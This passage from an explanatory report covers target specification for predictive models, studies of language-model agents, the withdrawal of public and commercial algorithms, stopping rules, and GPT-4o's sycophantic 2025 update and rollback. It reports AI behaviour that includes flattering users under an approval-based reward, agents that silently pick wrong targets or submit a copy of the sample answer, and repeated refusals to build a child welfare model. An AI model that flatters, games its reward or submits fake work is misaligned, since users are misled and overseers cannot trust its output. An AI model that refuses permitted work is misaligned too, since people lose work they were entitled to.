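| | Newer | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| Employment | Older | 20% | 51% | 99% |
| | Newer | 78% | 99% | 100% |

The newer models could evidently solve the problem, but they usually missed it without a description of the situation, except in the employment setting. Researchers who study cause and effect have used the employment dataset for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from that research. An organisation with its own unpublished records would probably get results closer to those in the other two settings.

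Explanations that named the problem while the code ignored it were less common outside child welfare. When the newer models received no hint, this mismatch appeared in 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. The text warned that the code did not predict what would happen without the intervention in 63 of the 86 mismatched responses on child welfare and all 21 on employment, but only 25 of the 60 on healthcare. Such a warning is useful to an analyst who reads it and knows how to fix the code, but the model's predictions will not include it.

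False reassurance was a separate problem, mostly in the older models. When those models had a plain description of the situation, about 8% of their responses included a misleading claim that the code estimated the right quantity, nearly always because it estimated something else. Such claims appeared in two of the newer models' 1,350 responses. Responses from both generations often left out the assumption that makes the method valid. When the request specified training only on people who had not received the intervention, such an assumption was stated in 21% of the newer models' correct responses and 2% of the older models'.

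A few responses questioned the task itself. The older models refused 44 times on ethical grounds to build the child welfare model, and 43 of those refusals came from one OpenAI model.

A model can get a perfect score in this study with a flawed target. In the healthcare setting, the correct code predicts what a patient would cost without extra care. This target has the same flaw as that of the commercial algorithm Obermeyer's team studied. Zhang and Coston had already chosen cost as the outcome, and they acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy.

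### Asking before choosing

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents that cannot tell which target people want will ask them. The researchers took 51 prediction tasks and obscured which column was the target. One task was originally to predict how many bicycles people would hire. The researchers renamed the column of bicycle hires "val_1", added an invented column, "val_2", with similar statistical properties, and told the agent to "predict value". Nothing in the data showed which column was the target.

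The five agents used models that have since been superseded, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They built a model for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks. Choosing at random would give the wrong column half the time, so these errors are less worrying than how rarely the agents said the choice was uncertain, which was in at most 4% of their final answers. When Stoisser and colleagues let them ask one question before starting, the error rate fell to between 2% and 24%.

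In another 61 tasks, the researchers kept the target but hid the metric. For example, an agent that had to find cacti in aerial photographs was not told whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Depending on the agent, between 16% and 62% of runs ended, again without warning from the agent, with a model suited to some other metric or with no real attempt, such as a copy of the sample answer.

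Changing the instructions about when to ask did not solve the problem. Agents encouraged to ask also asked questions when the task was clear, often about style. Under a more cautious instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of tasks with an unclear target and in none with a clear target, but GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric.

The rates may not carry over to ordinary work, where columns have informative names and managers give less precise answers than the software that replied in this experiment. But ambiguous requests are common. If the city asked an agent to find "bad claims", the agent would have to choose between predicting overpayments and predicting errors of any kind. If it didn't mention that choice, an analyst might not correct it, since the experts in Anthropic's experiment readily accepted their agent's choice of measure.

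### Combining what several people want

Some objectives have to balance the wishes of several people, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave language models the ratings that two people had assigned to five options and asked for a joint recommendation. One case looked like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
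| One user's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other user's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but one user would hate it. Option D is best for whichever user is less satisfied. Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 1,200 such conflicts, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings.

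When the request did not specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users reserved that decision for themselves, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 responses. In nearly all the others, they explained which option each approach led to and asked the users to choose. Under the same instruction, the models still recommended the users' favourite in 83% to 100% of cases when both users had the same one, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer.

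When the users left the decision to the models, all three always made a recommendation, but they balanced the users' interests differently. On the invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 79% of conflicts, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 81% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 53%. In a separate test, repeating an identical request changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Each model applied both rules perfectly when Du told it which to use, so lack of skill does not explain these results.

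Two people rating five options is a much simpler problem than setting *w*, the penalty for delaying a correct benefit payment. But if the city asked a language model to balance the wishes of claimants and taxpayers, it might get a different penalty from another company's model, or from the same model asked again. The city could avoid this by telling the model to set out the alternatives and leave the decision to the council.

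### Where companies draw the line

Alibaba's system comes closest to removing people from the process. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists "human-free operation" among its aims. Over 50 rounds, the system's agents read research papers, changed a shopping recommender's code and learned from the results. In one round they replaced the loss function, which raised the main score by 1.18%. In a seven-day A/B test, the resulting model increased advertising revenue by 1.85%. The team chose the scores before the run began and left the agents to decide how to raise them.

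Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, also uses software to help state the goal. The system in *AgentX* (2026) turns a loose request into a written record of the main objective, the changes it must not make, the guardrails and any open questions. It fills some gaps with cautious defaults and marks others for investigation. A person then approves, revises, postpones or rejects the ideas that pass its checks. The record lets this reviewer see what the software assumed, which finished code would not show. In three weeks, the system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes that were ready to launch. In a later version, described in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), agents develop models within limits set by each prediction task. Of 636 completed experiments, 560 beat the existing model on a standard measure of accuracy.

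NetEase, a Chinese games company, sets firmer limits on the recommender for its gaming community. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how engineers set the weights that combine clicks and watch time into one score, and decide how far each protected metric may fall. Conventional code checks that an agent's proposal does not alter the objective or the tests, and is designed to reject any change that breaches a limit, however high its score. YouTube's published guardrail, by contrast, is a sentence in a prompt, which a language model might misapply. NetEase's engineers also choose which changes to test on users and which to launch fully.

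A fixed objective does not guarantee real progress towards it. NetEase's software could accept a change after a single test and then measure later changes against the new version. If agents try 100 useless changes and five pass by luck, the software will record five improvements and later work will build on them, even though the product is no better. Zhang and colleagues found that the software had accepted about 4% to 5% of changes while its check for random variation was switched off, so they cannot say how many of those were lucky. Nine sets of changes later did well in tests on users, which is better evidence of progress.

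In these companies, software already writes and tunes reward functions and loss functions, and at YouTube it also decides which candidates to try on viewers. Its instructions name the top-level metrics, rank or weight them, and specify which other metrics must not be harmed. For predictions about people, the results also depend on someone explaining how past decisions affected the records and who may settle a conflict between interests. These instructions can be short, and the newer models followed them reliably in the experiments by Zhang and Coston and by Du. When the instructions were missing, the models usually went ahead without them.

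## Withdrawing a system

YouTube's agents already end experiments on model versions that perform badly, but people still decide whether the company should have a recommender at all. Such decisions are often slow, because fixing a fault usually costs less than giving up the system, and those with the power to stop it may have staked their reputations on it.

Withdrawal means ending the use of a system or of one version of it. Suppose the hypothetical city finds that its model flags too many claimants with irregular wages. It could repair the model by retraining it without the irregular-wages feature, or pause it for a month while analysts investigate. It could roll back to last year's version, which withdraws the new version but keeps the system. Or it could withdraw the whole system and let caseworkers choose claims themselves.

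The line between withdrawing a system and repairing it is not always sharp. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes what the software company Epic did after outsiders found flaws in its model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic kept the product but replaced almost everything about the old model. The second version had different inputs and a different target, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. This kind of repair can help when a system does its job badly, but it does not answer people who object to the job itself. For example, making a surveillance tool more accurate does not address objections to surveillance.

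### Who prompts it

Two studies have collected cases of withdrawal. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a British research group, documents 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Of these, 31 were in use, nine were at the pilot stage and three were in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums meant to prevent use, many of them on facial recognition, though some police forces may have tried the technology first.

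The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision:

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
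| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| A company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so the half of these governments counted in the first row did not necessarily find the problem unaided. Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. "Legal action" is a broad label, since nine of the 19 cases were bans passed by city councils.

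Some public bodies looked for evidence themselves. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to review PRECOBS, a crime prediction system it was trying out, and used their findings when it decided not to continue. Other governments ignored the evidence they had. Michigan kept using its system for detecting unemployment fraud, and Australia kept using Robodebt, despite critical reviews and press coverage.

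Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, including commercial products. By the time of the study, 24 had ended in abandonment, which the researchers define as a decision to stop developing or using a system because of actual or potential harm. They divide the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can repeat or overlap, and some campaigns skip one.

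Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, shows how the stages fit together. A user discovered that it gave harmful advice and posted about it on Instagram. In the dialogue that followed, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after other users objected. The association decided to abandon the chatbot. The "death" stage covers what happens next, including whether anyone compensates the people affected.

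Diagnosis is often the hardest phase for outsiders, who may not have access to the software or to realistic data. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers got around this by working with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. The coalition could then estimate how a proposed algorithm would change people's care before the state used it.

Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than government systems because their users knew about them and could complain or leave. People whom an agency scores may not know that the score exists. Pittsburgh, for example, tried out a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before the public heard of it. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to withdraw than software on which other work depended. Publicity sped up withdrawal. Oregon's child welfare agency stopped using a risk tool two weeks after an Associated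 Press story, although its pilot had run for four years. Lawsuits took much longer. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement.

The other factors were how openly an owner stated the system's purpose, whether outsiders could audit it, and whether lawmakers were willing to act. Passing a new law to ban a type of system generally took less time and money than persuading a court to apply an existing law.

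Neither study can show how often bad systems are withdrawn. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public information to build a timeline, and they counted a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. Their 24 cases include the crime prediction program PredPol, although dozens of American police departments had used it. Redden and colleagues found cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, which probably exaggerates the role of the press. Both studies may miss cases where a council quietly let a contract lapse.

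Motives are even harder to establish. Few of the organisations in the 40 campaigns explained their decisions publicly, and those that did usually cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also mattered in some cases. Redden and colleagues interviewed 23 people for 12 detailed case studies, but sometimes had to rely on published material because few people would talk. A minister who withdraws a system after losing an argument about discrimination may find it easier to say that the system was ineffective. Some of the 31 cases in the table's first row could have been explained this way.

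### Amsterdam and Zillow

Amsterdam tried to settle such questions before it adopted Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. The Dutch Algorithm Register recorded that the city would decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the project team first consulted a participation council of residents and interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought that using age was discriminatory and that the city would process too much personal data to find a few irregularities. The team removed some variables and went ahead with a pilot from April to August 2023.

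In the evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the evaluation could not determine whether it discriminated. Hans de Zwart, an outside researcher advising the project, recommended ending it because the city had not shown that the benefits justified the risk of automating unequal treatment. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped further development because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

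The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), a journalistic investigation, is more critical of the project and reports that biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to a related Pulitzer Center story. On either account, the alderman's choice to stop decided the outcome, since he could have extended the pilot and had advisers on both sides. But he held the model to a standard that the old method had never met. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city trained the model on past investigations, so any bias in it might have come from the staff who would now go back to choosing cases. Withdrawing the model avoided the risk of automating any such bias but did not reduce it among the staff.

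From 2018, the American property company Zillow used pricing models to buy homes, which it then renovated and resold, through a business called Zillow Offers. In October 2021 it paused new purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of work. Two weeks later it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in a single quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

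Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected. He considered adjusting the models and carrying on, but judged that further surprises would put too much of the company's money at risk. Press reports suggested that managers had also contributed to the problem by raising offers to win more houses. Zillow kept its public price estimates, known as Zestimates. An estimate that is a few per cent too high can wipe out the profit on a house the company buys, but may do little harm when it is only shown on a website.

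### Arkansas and South Africa

Zillow bore the cost of its own mistakes, but the system used in Arkansas harmed disabled people whose home care was paid for by Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state introduced an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of help each person received, and many people lost hours. One of them asked the state to stop using the algorithm and return to assessments by people. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had been cut.

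State officials resisted for three years, until a court invalidated the algorithm because of how the state had adopted it. The court did not have to decide how many hours of care anyone needed. Officials then had to develop another way to allocate care, which included training assessors. The state, not the vendor, paid the full $460,000 settlement to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others who had lost care received nothing.

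South Africa's dispute over automated grant checks is still in court. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to working-age adults who cannot support themselves. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants against government databases and asks banks about money entering their accounts. It refuses anyone whose account receives more than R624 in a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that this money could be a loan or belong to someone else.

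Two campaign groups challenged these rules, and the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) found that the databases were out of date and that the bank check could not distinguish income from other deposits. He declared the regulations authorising both checks unconstitutional, along with a rule that barred new evidence on appeal. Without the automated checks, SASSA could still use an applicant's declaration and a questionnaire.

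The effect of the checks is harder to measure than the judgment might suggest. New regulations in April 2022 lowered the income limit, required online applications and gave the bank check priority over the databases. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million in a month, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate stayed at about 69%, so approvals fell mainly because fewer people applied. Some people may have known they no longer qualified, while others may have been unable to apply online.

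Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, on appeal, the campaigners argued that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed. A tribunal that cannot consider new evidence has little chance of noticing that a database is wrong, so the high failure rate is little evidence that the checks are accurate. The government objects mainly to the cost. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

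The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The department responsible has postponed its plan for a permanent replacement until the court decides. In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) described the automated checks as still in use in September.

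Withdrawal depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. Amsterdam's alderman required evidence that the model would not discriminate, and ended it when the evidence was inconclusive. In Arkansas and South Africa, the systems kept running while the people affected gathered evidence against the systems. Those governments also saved money when their systems wrongly refused or reduced support, so the mistakes, unlike Zillow's, did not show up as losses in their accounts.

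### Letting a rule decide

An organisation can reduce delay by agreeing in advance on a stopping rule, a condition for suspending or ending a system's use. Software can then monitor the condition and act when it is met.

A drift alarm compares the cases a model handles now with the cases in its training data. One common measure, the population stability index, divides cases into groups and adds up, over all the groups,

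(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

By a popular rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose 10% of claimants had irregular wages when the city trained its model. The index is only 0.08 if that share doubles to 20%, but reaches 0.27 if it triples to 30%. An alarm set at 0.25 would therefore not go off if the share doubled. The index also measures change in the claimants, not in the model's accuracy, so someone has to find out whether the change matters.

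Stock exchanges have rules for halting trading automatically, without waiting for a person to decide. In the United States, trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. These halts occurred four times in March 2020. They are temporary, and trading resumes unless someone intervenes.

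An alarm may not be enough, as the trading firm Knight Capital showed in August 2012. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent a flood of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. The staff then tried to roll back the update by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A rule that stopped trading at a fixed loss would have made the loss far smaller.

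Companies can also replace models automatically. In a champion–challenger arrangement, the current model (the champion) handles most cases while a challenger handles a few or makes predictions in the background. If the challenger scores better by an agreed margin, it takes over. This process can replace one version with another but can never withdraw the whole system. If 12% of the claims flagged by the champion contain errors, compared with 14% of those flagged by the challenger, the software will install the challenger, even if the city considers anything below 20% unacceptable.

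### A stopping rule for benefit checks

Suppose the city's standard is that reviewers should find errors in 20% of the claims the model flags. After every 200 reviews, the city counts the claims with errors and stops using the model if there are 28 or fewer.

A good model would produce 40 errors on average, but the number would vary by chance. If each flagged claim has a 20% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the probability of a false stop is

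P(28 or fewer) = the sum, for *k* from 0 to 28, of C(200, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(200 − *k*),

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 200. The answer is about 2%. Now suppose that the model has deteriorated and only 12% of flagged claims contain errors, little better than the 10% that reviewers would find by choosing claims at random. Putting 0.12 and 0.88 into the same formula gives about 84%, so the rule would probably catch the problem at the first check. If it didn't, the chance of catching it by the second would be about 97%.

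Moving the limit by three errors in either direction changes the balance:

| Stop if reviewers find | Chance of stopping a model that meets the 20% standard | Chance of stopping a model that has fallen to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 errors or fewer | 0.4% | 64% |
| 28 errors or fewer | 2% | 84% |
| 31 errors or fewer | 6% | 94% |

The formula does not determine which row the city should use. Officials who worry most about disturbing honest claimants might prefer a limit of 31, while those who worry about losing a useful model might prefer 25. People also had to choose the standard of 20%, the decline they most wanted to detect (to 12%), and the number of cases (200). With 100 reviews and a limit of 14, the city would get an answer twice as fast, but the chance of a false stop would rise to 8% and the chance of catching the decline would fall to 78%.

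The risk of stopping a sound model by mistake grows with each check. At 1,000 reviews a year, the city would apply the rule five times, and a sound model would have about a 9% chance of a false stop in a year and more than a one-in-three chance over five years. The city therefore has to decide whether and how a stopped model can be restarted. If nobody may restart it, the city will probably lose a good model eventually, but if a manager can restart it after a quick look, the rule only creates a pause. A sensible compromise would be to suspend the model and require an independent check of a fresh sample before anyone restarts it.

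The rule also depends on how carefully reviewers look. If they become less careful, they will find fewer errors, which may trigger a stop even though the model has not changed. A model could also pass every check while flagging one group unfairly, because the rule counts errors but does not track who was reviewed. Amsterdam's alderman stopped a model that appeared to be accurate and would have stayed in use under this rule.

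### Legal duties to stop

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Article 20 will require a provider with reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. In the Act, "withdrawal" means only keeping a product from reaching further customers. Taking it away from existing users, or switching it off for them, is a "recall".

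These duties have the same postponed start dates as Article 14, starting in December 2027, so no user has yet had to suspend a system under Article 26. Article 79, which lets national authorities order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a risky system, is in a separate chapter with an original start date of August 2026. But authorities will have few breaches involving high-risk systems to pursue until the underlying duties apply. The Act's outright bans, such as that on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

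US federal agencies must safely discontinue any "high-impact" AI system that lacks the minimum safeguards set out in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, and a way for people to appeal.

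An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard by explaining in writing why the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede important work. Under the memorandum, an agency must therefore comply, justify an exception or stop using the system. The memorandum does not bind states, so it would not have helped people in Arkansas. It is also hard to tell how often agencies retire systems because of it. Their published AI inventories can list a system as retired, but that label alone does not show whether the memorandum was the reason.

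Older, more general laws have a clearer record. Johnson and colleagues cite a Dutch court that ended a welfare fraud system because it violated the right to privacy, and a US Federal Trade Commission order that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Neither decision depended on a law written for AI, though both came after people had been exposed to the systems.

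### What remains after shutdown

Turning software off does not undo its decisions. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, organisations did not revisit past decisions. Rejected job applications stayed rejected, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. British exam boards were an exception, replacing the grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments after protests in 2020. Software that one organisation stops using can also continue under a new name or owner. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker changed its name to Geolitica, and another company later acquired its technology.

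Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, gives the name "debris" to the effects that outlast a system. He distinguishes six kinds and suggests a question for detecting each:

| What persists | How to check |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the organisation | Do outsiders remain sceptical, even if the system never affected them? |
| Responsibility that nobody has accepted | Can the organisation name the person in charge of putting things right? |
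| Lost skills | Could staff do the work competently without the system? |
| Contaminated data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Dependent workflows | Do procedures still assume that the system's output exists? |
| Harm that nobody has remedied | Are particular people still suffering from its decisions? |

The city could easily leave such traces. If it withdraws its model but keeps a "high risk" label in each flagged claimant's file, caseworkers may go on checking those families more often and so find more of their errors. If the city later trains a new model on these reviews, the old model will influence the new one. Deleting the labels would help, but the city should first save a secure copy, because families may need it to prove that the old model had singled them out. Data protection law limits how long the city can keep the copy, so it would have to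 set a deletion date.

Frimpong's evidence varies in strength. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it penalised CVs containing the word "women's" and that engineers could not reliably remove the bias. The tool may have influenced the later habits of recruiters who had seen its recommendations, but Frimpong acknowledges that this is an inference, because no public account describes Amazon's hiring afterwards. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Youth protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases linked to the families' difficulties. In 2021, after the system had ended, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

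Frimpong proposes a protocol that begins before withdrawal, with written criteria for when to stop using a system. After deciding to withdraw the system, an organisation would preserve the decision logs, check its records for contamination, compare its procedures with those it used before, and assess whether staff can still do the work. It would also give people a way to challenge past decisions and name an officer responsible for the remaining harm. He has not tested the protocol, so it is unclear how much it would cost or whether it would reduce harm.

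He also sees why organisations might avoid the protocol. An agency that followed every step would collect evidence its victims could use in court, which it could avoid by quietly switching the system off. Frimpong therefore wants regulators or large customers to require the protocol, with some legal protection for staff who report failures honestly, as in aviation. The protection would need limits, because families harmed by the agency would lose one of their few ways to obtain compensation if it also shielded the agency from their claims.

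## GPT-4o: objective, testing, rollback and retirement

In spring 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released a version of its language model GPT-4o that flattered users, withdrew it within days, and then explained these decisions in more detail than companies usually give. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI finally removed it from the product in February 2026. Its history includes a change of objective, a launch, a rollback and two retirements. At each step, a person may have used their own judgment or chosen to follow a metric, or the metric may have determined the outcome without a person deciding.

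### Thumbs up as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Staff first train it on examples of good answers. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training software makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

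The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

A new signal can have this effect even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *b*, the totals are

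candid: 0.8 + 0.4*b*

flattering: 0.5 + 0.9*b*.

The candid answer scores higher when *b* is 0.5, at 1.00 to 0.95, but the flattering answer scores higher when *b* is 0.7, at 1.13 to 1.08. The primary signal still gives the candid answer 0.3 points more, but the thumbs signal now outweighs that difference. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

The update also included changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model favour flattering answers. For example, if a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.12, the candid answer stays ahead after any two changes but falls behind after all three. A team that tested each change separately would miss the problem.

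Users' ratings can be a poor measure of a model's candour. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. For example, the author of a business plan is not the best judge of whether it deserves praise. According to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished, OpenAI had also trained earlier versions of GPT-4o on users' preferences between millions of pairs of slightly different answers.

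People decided to add the thumbs signal, but there is no evidence that anyone decided to make the model more flattering. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written guide to how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. The staff apparently did not know that they were choosing between more flattery and less, so in that sense the combined reward, rather than a decision by staff, determined how much the model would flatter. Lambert reports that some respected AI researchers believe the change was intentional, but he calls it an error in training and evaluation.

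### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests with some of its users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had therefore chosen a candidate mainly by metrics before anyone decided whether to launch it.

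The evidence on HH was mixed. OpenAI says its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but decided to launch it given the positive signals from users.

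At this step, people at OpenAI chose to follow the metrics. No rule required them to release the version that won the A/B test, and OpenAI says it considered withholding it. Their decision determined whether that version was released, but they made it with poor information.

Accounts differ on how poorly informed the launch decision was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's concern never reached the formal test results. But if the people who approved the launch had read the channel, they overruled a specific warning. Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

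The A/B test was also a weaker check than it appeared, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the result could not show whether that approval was a good guide.

Lambert has some sympathy for OpenAI. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says researchers are used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling. The testers were right this time, but one case cannot show how often such feelings are right. Outsiders heard about these doubts because the launch went wrong, and would probably never hear about testers' unease before a launch that went well.

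### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, staff monitoring feedback and early use had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

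People decided on the rollback despite the earlier test results, and OpenAI has not described any stopping rule that required it. Public complaints led to the rollback in three days, after the testers' doubts had not stopped the launch.

OpenAI chose to restore a version from late March, known as GG, and said that its responses were more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding, so it again put measured gains ahead of a fault for which it had no established test.

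The rollback therefore did not end the problem. Some of the most serious complaints also concern conversations that began before the April update. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and announce even small updates. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published at the time of the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

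These changes give testers' judgment a formal place in the decision, but OpenAI has not said who can block a launch or how serious a doubt must be to justify blocking one. Long-term satisfaction could also be a misleading measure, since someone might happily use a chatbot every day for a year while becoming more isolated.

OpenAI still had commercial targets. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Anyone who wanted to delay a popular version would have had to argue against this target, though the target does not show that the company broke its promises.

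### Removal and return

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 | Most ChatGPT users |
| Within days | Restored GPT-4o as an option | Paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ordinary use in ChatGPT | Remaining subscribers |
| 17 February 2026 | Removed the chat version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API | Developers using that version in their own software |
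| 3 April 2026 | Removed it from Custom GPTs, which customers configure for particular tasks | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers |

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users complained about broken workflows and others about losing a source of comfort. Three days later, Altman said that GPT-4o would return and called it "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

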